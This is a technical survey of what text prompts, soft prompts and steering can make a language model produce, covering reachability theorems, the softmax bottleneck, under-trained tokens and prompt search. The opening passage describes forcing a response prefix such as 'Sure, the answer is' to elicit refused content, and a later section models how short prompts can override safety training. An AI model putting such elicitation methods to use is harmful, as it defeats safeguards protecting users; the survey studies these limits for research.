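They argue that many attacks that do reveal new information still fit their framework. An attacker can force the model to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, the answer is", after which it tends to continue with content it would otherwise refuse to give. But this works because the forced phrase becomes part of the model's input, whereas in the theorem's setting the input still consists of the optimized vectors. Anyone who can choose input vectors could also insert the phrase's embeddings directly, without relying on surjectivity.

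Jiang and Haghtalab recommend against relying on safety training alone, and they describe filters that check a model's output as the other main approach. This is sensible advice, but surjectivity adds little support for it. A program that echoes its input and an untrained transformer are both surjective, but neither is dangerous in the way a capable model might be. Jiang and Haghtalab also note that a model that isn't surjective may still produce every harmful output.

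They also conclude that if a suitable input can produce any sentence, a model's reproduction of a copyrighted sentence doesn't prove that its developer trained it on that sentence. The GPT-2 experiment shows this for optimized input vectors, since the model reproduced news that didn't exist when it was trained. Kuratov and colleagues' success with new fan fiction is stronger evidence because they used only one vector per passage.

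The conclusion doesn't apply to text prompts much shorter than their targets, which are the prompts that Schwarzschild and colleagues' compression ratio identifies. If someone types the title of a novel and the model writes several pages of it word for word, most of that text must come from the model's parameters.

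## Which outputs can no text prompt reach?

An optimizer that sets every input vector can make a transformer's layers produce any output vector, but a text prompt can use only the vectors in the model's embedding table. Showing which outputs this puts out of reach takes a proof, or at least a known cause in the trained model, because failed searches aren't enough. Some known obstacles rule out a token, others a probability distribution, and others only an activation, in which case the model may still be able to write any text.

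### How far a prompt can move one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit for a single self-attention layer. The layer receives m vectors of imposed text and k prompt vectors, which the optimizer can choose freely, each of any length up to M_u. The goal is to make the layer output a particular vector y* at one of the imposed positions.

Attention outputs a weighted average. The layer multiplies each input vector by a matrix, called the value matrix, and averages the results. The weight of each input is proportional to e^s, where the score s measures how relevant that input is to the position in question. The proof compares what the prompt and the imposed text can contribute to this average:

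1. Let g be the sum of e^s over the imposed vectors. Because all the vectors have limited length, no prompt vector can score above some number α, so the sum over the prompt is at most k·e^α.
2. Without a prompt, the layer would output some vector x at this position. A prompt takes weight away from the imposed text, which shrinks x but doesn't change its direction. The imposed text keeps at least g/(g + k·e^α) of the weight.
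3. Let p be the length of the component of x that is orthogonal (perpendicular) to y*. At least p·g/(g + k·e^α) of it remains, and the prompt's contribution has to cancel it exactly.
4. The value matrix stretches a vector by a factor of at most σ_v. The prompt's contribution is therefore no longer than σ_v·M_u times the largest share of the weight it can take, k·e^α/(g + k·e^α).
5. The denominators are the same and drop out, so cancellation is impossible if

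p > k·γ, where γ = e^α·σ_v·M_u / g

The factor γ limits how much each prompt token can counteract the imposed text. When the imposed vectors score highly with each other, g is large and γ is small. Suppose p = 4, g = 5, α = 0.5 and σ_v = M_u = 1. Then γ is about 0.33, and no prompt of 12 or fewer tokens can produce y*. The theorem doesn't rule out a prompt of 13 tokens.

The result depends heavily on M_u, because α is proportional to M_u and appears in an exponent. If the prompt vectors in the example could be twice as long, γ would rise to about 1.09, and the theorem would exclude only prompts of up to three tokens. The formula for γ contains M_u and the layer's parameters, although Bhargava and colleagues write that γ depends only on the imposed text. For a text prompt in the first layer, M_u is the length of the longest token embedding. For a soft prompt whose vectors can be arbitrarily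 long, the theorem excludes nothing. It also can't show that an output is unreachable at every prompt length, since k·γ eventually exceeds any p as the prompt gets longer.

The bound on the scores assumes the worst case for every vector, so γ could be very large in a real model. If α were 20, e^α would be about 485 million. The experiments on Falcon and Llama don't calculate γ, so they don't show whether the theorem excludes anything in a trained model.

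The theorem excludes an internal state, the output of one attention layer. In a full transformer, a residual connection, an MLP and many more layers follow. By the second layer, the vectors at the imposed positions contain information from the prompt, so they are no longer fixed. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to complete transformer blocks as an open problem. Even a proof for the whole stack would have to exclude every vector that leads to a given token to show that no prompt can produce that token.

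### Distributions the output layer can't produce

The output layer gives a stronger limit because it applies to soft prompts and activation steering as well as text, all of which act before this layer. Each token's score is an inner product with the last layer's output vector b, so in Llama 3 8B, 4,096 numbers determine 128,256 scores. The possible next-token distributions form a space of 128,255 dimensions, since the probabilities must add up to one. The distributions the model can produce form a set of at most 4,096 dimensions, so almost every distribution is out of reach.

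Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) credits a 2017 paper by Yang and colleagues with formalizing it. Normalization just before the output layer narrows the possibilities slightly further. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that this normalization confines a model's scores to the surface of an ellipsoid.

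The limit can exclude simple distributions. Suppose b has two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens, with vectors A = (1, 1), B = (−1, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (1, −1). Each token ranks first for some b. But A and C always have opposite scores, and so do B and D. If A and C are equally likely, their scores must both be zero, and then B and D together take at least half of the probability. So no prompt can make this model split nearly all of its probability evenly between A and C.

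Real models have thousands of dimensions, so the constraint on any small set of tokens is much looser. It may still measurably affect ordinary text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) names the bottleneck as a possible reason models' next-token probabilities differ from the frequencies in their training data.

### Tokens that can never rank first

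The output layer can also exclude a token under greedy decoding. Change the example so that A = (0, 2), B = (−2, −1), C = (2, −1) and D = (0, 0):

| b | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | A |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | B |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | C |
| (0, −1) | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B and C tie |

D never ranks first alone. Its vector is the average of the other three, so its score is always the average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest of the three. The same holds for any token whose vector lies inside the triangle ABC, because every point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners. Sampling can still produce D, with a maximum probability of 25% when b is zero.

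*Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) proves more generally that if a token's vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, some other token is always at least as likely, so the token's probability can never exceed one half. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all.

They also looked for such words in small recurrent models with 50 to 200 dimensions. An exact test was too slow, so they used an approximation, which labeled between about 2,000 and 6,200 words per model as interior. These counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers set the method's cutoff so that it would label at least 1,000 words. In the weaker type of model, the labeled words did have low probabilities. At 100 dimensions, the 500 most successful interior words had an average maximum probability of 0.018%,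 against 31% for randomly chosen words. In the stronger type of model at 200 dimensions, the average for interior words was 40%, so close to the ceiling of 50% that the method had probably mislabeled some of them.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that checks, for each token, whether any vector b gives it a higher score than every other token. The test is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that software can either solve or prove unsolvable. To save time, they first try a search that starts with b equal to the token's own vector and, whenever another token scores higher, reflects b across the boundary where the two tie.

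None of the seven language models tested, including GPT-2, had an excluded token. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, and all 13 came from one family. Nearly all of these tokens were single characters or garbled fragments, and only two were word stems. Higher dimensions make the problem rarer. With random vectors for 10,000 tokens, the researchers expect no excluded tokens above about 30 dimensions, and GPT-2 has at least 768.

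*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) later applied the code from Grivas and colleagues to two more language models and also found no excluded tokens. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how a customer could find excluded tokens from a model's outputs alone when its parameters are secret.

Some models also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. If D had a bias of 1, it would rank first when b is zero or very short. Demeter and colleagues argue that biases don't remove the limit, but this example shows that they can. Grivas and colleagues include biases in their test and point out that a bias may make a token rank first only in a small region that the rest of the network never reaches.

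The same caution applies to their main result, because a token passes the test if some vector b ranks it first, whether or not any text prompt can produce such a vector.

### Tokens the model barely saw in training

Some tokens pass the geometric test but almost never appear in a model's output. Developers usually build the vocabulary before training the model, often from different text, so it can contain tokens that are rare or absent in the training data. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in the GPT-2 vocabulary. A model may write nonsense when its prompt contains such a token.

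At every step, training lowers the scores of tokens that were not the correct answer. If a token is never the correct answer, its output vector only moves away from the vectors the model usually produces, and the model learns to give it a very low score. If the model stores input embeddings separately, the token's input embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks toward zero.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these traces to find candidates in each model's vocabulary. They tested the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, using repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed undertrained if its probability stayed below 1% on all the prompts.

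| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The confirmed under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Pythia has very few, probably because its developers built its vocabulary from the Pile, which is also its training data. GPT-J has about three times as many as GPT-2, although the two models share a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo suggest this is because GPT-J's training data differ more from the text used to build that vocabulary.

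The 67 tokens in GPT-2 XL show how the two tests differ. If Grivas and colleagues' finding for GPT-2 also holds for this largest version, each token has some vector b that ranks it first, yet none of the repetition prompts raised any of them above 1%. Land and Bartolo used only a few fixed prompts, so an optimizer might still find one that does.

Bhargava and colleagues' search missed 54% of target tokens sampled uniformly from the vocabulary. Under-trained tokens probably explain few of these failures. Even if 1% of Falcon-7b's vocabulary were under-trained and the search missed all of those tokens, they would account for only about 2% of the failures.

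Even if a model can't output a token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", it could still write the same text with shorter tokens. The models that Land and Bartolo tested build long tokens by merging shorter ones, which stay in the vocabulary.

### Why different activations don't cover the whole space

The remaining obstacle concerns activations. The proof in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different text prompts almost surely (with probability one) give different activations at the last position runs as follows:

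1. Take two different prompts, and let h be the squared distance between their activations, as a function of the model's parameters.
2. If the activation function is smooth enough, as GeLU is, h is real-analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly around every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. A single parameter setting that gives the two prompts different activations therefore shows that equality is an exception. If the prompts differ only in an early token, for example, one attention head can copy that token's information to the last position.
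4. Random initialization lands on the exceptional set with probability zero. Steps of gradient descent can't squeeze a region with volume onto a set without any, so training preserves the property.

A function can be injective without being surjective. Doubling, for example, gives every whole number a different result but never produces an odd number. Similarly, there are only countably many text prompts, so they leave nearly all of the activation space empty. In the paper's title, "invertible" means only that one can recover a prompt from an activation it produced. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that strict invertibility requires a function to be both injective and surjective.

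### Activations that only steering produces

Although there are gaps between prompt activations, a steered activation could still coincide with a prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues prove that it lands in a gap, using the same method with one prompt's activation replaced by a steered one. This is easy to believe for a random steering vector, since a random shift has zero probability of hitting one of countably many points. In practice, researchers compute the vector from the model itself, as the difference between its average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. The argument still works because this vector is also a real-analytic function of the parameters.

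Mishra and colleagues also prove that if one chooses a vector to match another prompt's activation at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next position.

The theorem about contrasting prompts assumes that the prompts don't all have the same length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. The researchers write that all practical sets meet these conditions, but prompts for chat models usually don't meet the second one, because they begin and end with the same formatting markers. However, the step of the proof that compares final tokens fails only if every prompt in one set ends in one token and every prompt in the other ends in a different one.

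A more serious limitation is that the theorems assume exact real numbers. An activation in Llama 3 8B stored in 16-bit numbers can encode at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens, the same as a soft-prompt vector. Some longer prompts must therefore share an activation, and counting prompts and activations no longer guarantees that a steered activation matches no prompt. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rounding, though a model compressed to 4-bit numbers behaved like the others in their tests.

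Their experiments used three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, two steering vectors and ten prompts per vector. The researchers tried to recover a prompt from the steered activations one position at a time, testing every vocabulary token and keeping the one that matched. This recovered the original prompt from normal activations, but with steering it failed at the first token every time. That is weak evidence that no prompt produces the steered activations, because the first position has only one possible activation per vocabulary token, and the method considers only prompts of the same length as the original. When the researchers chose the nearest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it normally.

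In a second test, the question came after up to 64 examples of the steered behavior. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often showed the behavior, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

They also optimized soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors, but these failed to reproduce the steered responses. Their theorems don't cover soft prompts, and Kuratov and colleagues made a model of the same size and family write 512 chosen tokens from one vector. The failure is therefore probably due to the optimization rather than a real limit, which also makes the failed searches for text prompts weaker evidence of a limit.

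The most informative experiment on outputs comes from Mishra and colleagues, who put a steered response into the prompt and told Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to copy it. The model reproduced the text exactly, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. A prompt can therefore produce the same words as steering, so their claim that no real prompt produces steered behavior can only be true of the internal computation. The experiment doesn't test whether a prompt could elicit the response without containing it.

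Which outputs no text prompt can reach depends on how close prompt activations can come to steered ones, which Mishra and colleagues plan to study. For the text a model writes, this distance matters only relative to how far an activation can move before the next token changes.

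## Can a prompt make a fixed model perform any task?

People usually want a prompt to do more than produce one particular text. A prompt for translating English into French has to work for every English sentence that follows it. A task here is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and a prompt makes a model perform the task if the same prompt leads to the right output for every input.

### Why reaching every string isn't enough

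Suppose a model ignores its question and repeats the first token of the prompt. For any question, some prompt makes it answer "yes" and another makes it answer "no". But the questions "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 8 prime?" have four possible pairs of answers, and with any one prompt this model gives the same answer to both, so no prompt makes it answer both correctly.

Performing every task takes more information in the prompt than reaching every output. Reaching every output allows a different prompt for each pair of input and output, while a task is a mapping that one prompt must produce for all inputs at once. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 2^1000 possible answer keys, so at 15.6 bits per text token, prompts must be allowed to run to at least 65 tokens to cover them all. If the inputs can be arbitrarily long, there are uncountably many mappings and only countably many text prompts, so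 no model can perform every task.

Theorems about "any task" therefore cover a limited class of tasks. Some apply to a transformer designed for the proof, and others apply to the models people train.

### A prompt as a program

A function is computable if some program can calculate it, given enough time and memory. There are only countably many programs, so counting doesn't rule out a text prompt for each. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that one finite transformer has a prompt for every computable function, a property called Turing completeness. The prompt is a program, and they design the transformer to run it:

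1. They define a simple machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions move a tape's head by one cell, write a digit, jump to another instruction if the current cell holds a certain digit, or halt.
2. The prompt lists the instructions in order, using a vocabulary of 23 tokens. The token A1, for example, writes a 1 on tape A.
3. The input follows the prompt, in the form of the steps that would write it onto tape A.
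4. The transformer generates a log of the program's execution. To recover what a cell holds, its attention retrieves an earlier step at which the head was in the same place.
5. When the program halts, the transformer writes the result between two markers.

The prompt's length depends on the function but not on the input. A two-tape machine with K states, not counting the halting state, becomes a program of 27K + 1 instructions. A jump takes one token for every instruction it passes over, so the prompt can grow with the square of K. A function that a Turing machine computes in t steps needs a log of at most t·log t tokens, up to a constant factor.

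Earlier results already implied that such a transformer exists. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and Pérez and colleagues had shown that transformers can simulate Turing machines. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and present their explicit, efficient construction as the contribution. Their theorem does not cover models trained on text. It also requires exact arithmetic, unlimited space for the log, and hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position. Real models use softmax attention and have a limited context window.

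### Soft prompts as lookup tables

For soft prompts, the usual question is whether they can make a frozen network approximate any reasonably smooth function. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, consider functions that turn m vectors with d entries each into m vectors of the same size, and whose outputs never change more than L times as much as their inputs. For any L and any allowed average error, they construct a transformer that can approximate every such function, each with its own soft prompt. The proof works by numbering the functions:

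1. Round all entries, which lie between 0 and 1, to multiples of δ. This leaves G = (1/δ)^(d·m) possible inputs and the same number of outputs.
2. There are G^G mappings between them. Give each one a number.
3. Encode the number in a soft prompt, with entries also rounded to multiples of δ. A prompt of k vectors can take (1/δ)^(d·k) values, so k must be at least m·G.
4. Build a transformer that looks up the output for the given number and input.

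With two input vectors of two entries each and δ = 0.1, the construction needs 20,000 prompt vectors. With one input vector of 768 entries, the width of Pythia 160M, it needs about 10^231 prompt vectors, even if each entry can take only two values. Most of the numbered mappings are not smooth, so a more careful construction could use shorter prompts.

Other constructions use fewer attention heads or a shorter prompt. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough for prefix tuning, which places the optimized vectors inside the attention layers, though the number of layers grows in proportion to sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shortens the prompt by putting a specially designed activation function in the first of eight layers. *Memory Limitations of Prompt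 Tuning in Transformers* points out that Wang and colleagues chose their transformers' weights to suit prompt tuning, as did Petrov and colleagues, who proved a similar result.

A more recent theorem doesn't require designed weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that soft prompts can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate a broad class of smooth functions. They use an old statistical method, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts the value of a function at x by averaging known examples (x_i, y_i):

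f(x) ≈ Σ y_i · exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²) / Σ exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²)

Nearby examples get the most weight, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Softmax attention computes the same kind of average. Hsu and Lai solve a system of linear equations to find prompt vectors that make the attention scores match the exponents in this formula. The prompt then works as a table of examples, and the network interpolates between them.

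An untrained network has no skills to bring out, so in this case the soft prompt supplies the whole task. Getting a trained model to perform a task with a soft prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model had already learned it, especially if the prompt is long. The theorem covers only numerical outputs, so it doesn't show that a prompt can make a random network write text token by token.

### What changing the weights can add

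Wang and colleagues also prove that soft prompts have limits. Given a one-layer transformer whose weights meet some conditions, they construct small datasets that no soft prompt, however long, can make it reproduce exactly.

Attention limits what a prompt can do because it takes averages. Suppose two inputs end in the same token. At that position, the prompt pulls both outputs toward the same vector c, though possibly by different amounts. Each output must therefore lie on the line between c and the output without a prompt. Say the outputs without a prompt are (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the task is to turn them into (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then c would have to lie directly above both (0, 0) and (1, 0), which is impossible. Fine-tuning can change the parameters, so it only has to add (0, 1) to the constant that the layer adds to every output.

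Their comparison with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by adding a low-rank matrix to the weights, is less conclusive. They show that in a single layer, a soft prompt needs at least on the order of n trainable numbers to memorize n examples, while LoRA needs at most on the order of n, so both methods could need about the same number.

For deeper transformers, they give conditions under which a prompt can fit only datasets whose inputs all have different outputs. This doesn't by itself rule out a classifier, which gives many inputs the same label, because the result concerns exact output vectors, and two different vectors can decode to the same token.

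In practice, soft prompts can come close to fine-tuning. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that, for Google's T5 models with more than a billion parameters, tuning a soft prompt worked nearly as well as tuning the whole model, even though the prompt for each task was less than 0.01% of the model's size. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) still argue in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that prompting has some fundamental limits that only changing the weights can overcome. They describe a prompt as evidence for a predictor that has already learned a range of possible tasks.

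### Which tasks text prompts can solve

Yu and colleagues, whose counting bound limits what short prompts can do, also study tasks that assign one answer to each of N questions. They prove that some fixed transformer can produce any set of answers, given the right text prompt, if no question is the beginning of another and the answers have a maximum length. The prompt is roughly as long as all the answers written one after another, or about 1,000 tokens for 100 questions with ten-token answers.

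Without a maximum length, no transformer of the kind they study can do this for every set of questions. Yu and colleagues prove it with two questions of equal length whose answers share a very long text y and differ only in the last token:

1. Each prompt can make only finitely many sets of answers likely. If y is long enough, some choice of y therefore requires a very long prompt.
2. At the last step, the model's input is the prompt, the question and y. The two inputs differ only in the few tokens of the question.
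3. Softmax attention gives every position some weight, and the scores have an upper limit. As the prompt and y grow, the question's share of the weight shrinks toward zero, and the model's predictions for the two questions become nearly identical.
4. The model can't give high probability to one final token after the first question and a different one after the second.

This may require extremely long texts. If a relevant token can outscore every other token by 20, it keeps at least 99% of the weight until there are about five million other tokens.

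The theorem appears to conflict with Turing completeness, since a short program can answer two questions differently after any amount of shared text. Hardmax attention, which can pick out one token however long the input is, explains the apparent conflict better than Yu and colleagues' point that Qiu and colleagues built their transformer specially. Their explanation falls short because the theorem covers every softmax transformer of the form Yu and colleagues define, including specially built ones.

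The same dilution affects prompts much shorter than the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that such a prompt barely changes the average loss per token when the answer is long enough. Their conclusion that short prompts do little for long tasks doesn't follow for generated text. Suppose a prompt raises the probability of an answer's first token from one in a million to 90% and changes nothing else. Over 10,000 tokens, the average loss falls by only about 0.0014 per token, but the whole answer becomes 900,000 times as likely. An instruction to write in French could work this way, because a model that has started in French tends to continue in French.

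Once a prompt exceeds some length, which depends on the model and the answer, the model responds almost identically to any two questions that have the same length and the same last token. With N such questions and N different answers, the average loss is then at least about ln N, the loss from guessing among the answers at random.

Yu and colleagues ran a small experiment with 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many each model solved on its first attempt.

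| Prompt | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A request for a step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| Hints condensed from that problem's solution | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The hints for all 90 problems together | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

The hints give the core ideas of each solution in about a tenth of its length, so the third row measures how well the models use help. Only the prompts in the second and fourth rows stay the same for every problem. The prompt with all the hints still raised scores well above those without a prompt, although some models applied hints from the wrong problem. So these models were far from the point where the prompt makes a model ignore the question.

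A prompt that works on sample questions can also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to rule this out grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, their bound requires about 890,000 samples to guarantee with 95% confidence that success rates on the samples and on new questions differ by at most ten percentage points. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each possible prompt shows that about 54,000 are enough. They also construct a transformer for which a 462-token prompt can fit 1,000 samples perfectly but solve fewer than 5% of all questions.

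### The difficulty of finding a prompt

Even if a suitable prompt exists, finding it may be infeasible. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a transformer has a text prompt for a task, within a length limit that grows polynomially with the answer's length. This means one can quickly check a proposed prompt by running the model, but nobody knows a fast method that solves every case.

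The proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a search for a prompt. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. From any formula, Yu and colleagues build a transformer with one token per variable and one per clause:

1. The prompt sets the variables. It repeats the tokens of the true variables many times and leaves out the others.
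2. The first layer computes each token's share of the input, which tells the later computation which variables are true.
3. The target answer is a list of clause tokens. The weights make the next token likely only if the prompt's values satisfy the current clause.
4. The full answer therefore reaches a probability of one half only if the values satisfy every clause.

The result holds even for one question with one answer and for greedy decoding, so it also applies to reaching a single output. But it describes the worst case, and the model and its vocabulary grow with the formula. It doesn't imply that finding prompts for a particular trained model is hard, and the searches by Bhargava and colleagues often succeeded within minutes. Yu and colleagues add that their result concerns finding the best possible prompt and doesn't extend to gradient methods that find only a locally good one.

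### Measuring the distance to a task

A long enough soft prompt can supply a task by itself, so the length required may be more informative than whether any prompt works. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) proposes this length as a measure of how far a model is from a behavior. The *conditional distance* is the smallest number of prompt vectors that brings the model's loss on the task down to a chosen threshold T.

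In one test, Nordby tried to make Pythia models repeat a string indefinitely by inserting a soft prompt into passages of web text, so the same vectors had to work after many different openings. The table gives the average loss per token for strings of one and nine tokens.

| Vectors | 70M, 1 token | 160M, 1 token | 410M, 1 token | 70M, 9 tokens | 160M, 9 tokens | 410M, 9 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
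| 0 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 15.46 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.177 | 0.158 | 6.42 | 4.04 | 2.82 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 2.37 | 1.92 | 1.82 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 0.370 | 0.557 |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.0023 |

A loss of 0.158 corresponds to a typical probability of about 85% for each correct token, and a loss of 1.81 to about 16%. With one vector, larger models did better on both strings. But the distance depends on the threshold T. Counting only the lengths Nordby tested, the distance for the nine-token string at T = 1 is 64 vectors for the smallest model and 16 for the other two. At T = 0.01, it is 64 for all three.

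These distances are probably overestimates, because the optimizer may have missed better prompts. Kuratov and colleagues allowed about ten times as many training steps as Nordby's 512 and got 80 tokens of book text from one vector on Pythia 160M, although that vector didn't have to work after varied openings. Nordby reports that training was unstable, especially for a five-token string. With 16 vectors, the 410M model had a loss of 1.40 on that string, which was higher than its loss on the nine-token string.

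Nordby found that chess required much longer prompts. The model had to predict the moves in games from the website Lichess, given the players' ratings. The 160M model's loss fell from 2.40 without a prompt to 0.91 with 1,024 vectors, but even then it struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suspects that the model has little hidden chess ability and that the prompt mostly improved surface features such as the format of the moves. With 768 entries per vector, the 1,024 vectors contain about 786,000 numbers, so the prompt itself could hold a lot of information that the model never learned.

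## Do optimized prompts select learned behaviors or produce new ones?

A ten-token text prompt carries about 156 bits, which is too little to encode a whole skill, though a soft prompt with hundreds of thousands of numbers might encode one. Most of what a model does after the text prompt must therefore come from its parameters. The prompt may select something the model learned from human text, such as the tone of an angry forum post. Or it may be so unlike the training text that the model's response is an accident of the parameters, with no counterpart in human writing.

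The mixture account is a precise version of the idea that prompts only select learned behaviors. In this account, the model is a weighted blend of learned sources of text, and the prompt is evidence about which source the text comes from.

### The prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, group the sources into two components, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊). The model's probability for any string s is then

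M(s) = α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s)

where α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. A prompt u changes the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence:

odds of P₋ after u = α/(1 − α) × P₋(u)/P₊(u)

Suppose α is one in a million, and each prompt token is four times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Each token then multiplies the odds by four:

| Prompt tokens | Weight of P₋ |
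|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 12 | 94% |
| 15 | 99.9% |

The component's weight barely changes for several tokens and then rises quickly. Reaching even odds takes about ln(1/α)/ln 4 tokens, so the required length grows only with the logarithm of the component's rarity. If α were one in a trillion, 20 tokens would be enough.

An optimizer can also pick tokens that favor P₋ much more strongly. If P₋ gives a token a probability of one half and P₊ gives it one in 100,000, the token multiplies the odds of P₋ by 50,000. Two such tokens would raise the weight on P₋ from one in a million to 99.96%. So the mixture account can explain why very short optimized prompts sometimes work.

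Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem about behavior. They score each sentence from −1 (bad) to +1 (good), and assume that P₋ has an average score of at most some negative number γ after every prompt. They also assume that each sentence drawn from P₋ shifts the log odds toward P₋ by more than β on average. A prompt of

(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4)

sentences can then bring the average score of the model's next sentence below γ + η, for any margin η.

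For Meta's LLaMA models, they estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20 per sentence. With η = 0.01, the formula gives between 1.2 and 7.2 sentences. Safety training that made the bad behavior a thousand times rarer would add ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 to the sum in brackets, which would raise the result by less than one and a half sentences even at β = 5.

To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show the negative side of a trait they call agreeableness. They then prompted the original model with sentences sampled from the copy. The original model's output distribution moved toward the copy's, and the estimated ratio ln(1/α)/β was 3 sentences, similar to the prompt length at which the original model's behavior changed. Putting a default aligning prompt first delayed the change by about one sentence.

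This modestly supports the mixture account. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to extract a model's true components, so the fine-tuned copy is only a stand-in for P₋. The prompts also openly expressed the behavior, and any model that continues in the manner of its context would respond similarly, whether or not a mixture describes it.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to activation steering. In its model, examples in the prompt act as evidence, and a steering vector changes the sources' prior weights. The two effects add in the log odds. In the example above, steering that raised α from one in a million to one in a thousand would halve the number of tokens needed for even odds, from ten to five. The paper reports the S-shaped growth in behavior that this predicts as the number of examples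 increases, and a shift proportional to the strength of steering. An S-shaped curve is weak evidence by itself, because softmax produces one whenever one option's score rises steadily relative to another's, whatever the cause.

### When everything reachable is a blend

With any number of sources, the probability of a continuation y after a prompt u is

M(y | u) = Σ wᵢ(u)·Pᵢ(y | u)

where wᵢ(u) is the updated weight of source i. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Whatever the prompt, the model therefore can't give a continuation more probability than the most favorable source would give it after the same prompt. This limit on prompting depends on three assumptions:

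- The formula for M(s) must hold for every string, including strings that never occur in the training text.
- Someone must specify the sources independently of the model's behavior, for instance as kinds of documents in the training data.
- The prompt must be text, because the update needs the probability of the prompt under each source. A soft prompt has no such probability.

Without the second assumption, the account rules nothing out. One could call "all strings that begin with u" a source and give it the weight M(u). Anything the model did after u would then count as the behavior of a source, even if it were an accident of the parameters.

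Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by arguing that a model assigns probabilities according to the statistics of its training text, which comes from many sources. That makes the training distribution a mixture, but the model only approximates that distribution. The first assumption is hardest to defend for the strings that optimizers find, since these almost never occur in training.

A perfect blend of learned sources could still produce some new outputs under greedy decoding. Suppose one source gives token A 60% and C 40%, and another gives B 60% and C 40%. At equal weights, the blend gives A and B 30% each and C 40%, so greedy decoding picks C, which neither source ranks first. The limit on probability still holds, since C has a probability of 40% in the blend and in both sources.

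### Why imitation leaves rare inputs open

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) excludes unusual inputs. It calls a sentence meaningful if you can build it by cutting up, joining and completing pieces of text from the internet. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model generate that sentence almost surely within a limited number of steps. It describes a well-trained chatbot as one that maps meaningful input to meaningful output with high probability. It makes no such claim for gibberish input, because the model is then outside its training distribution and its reachable set is unpredictable.

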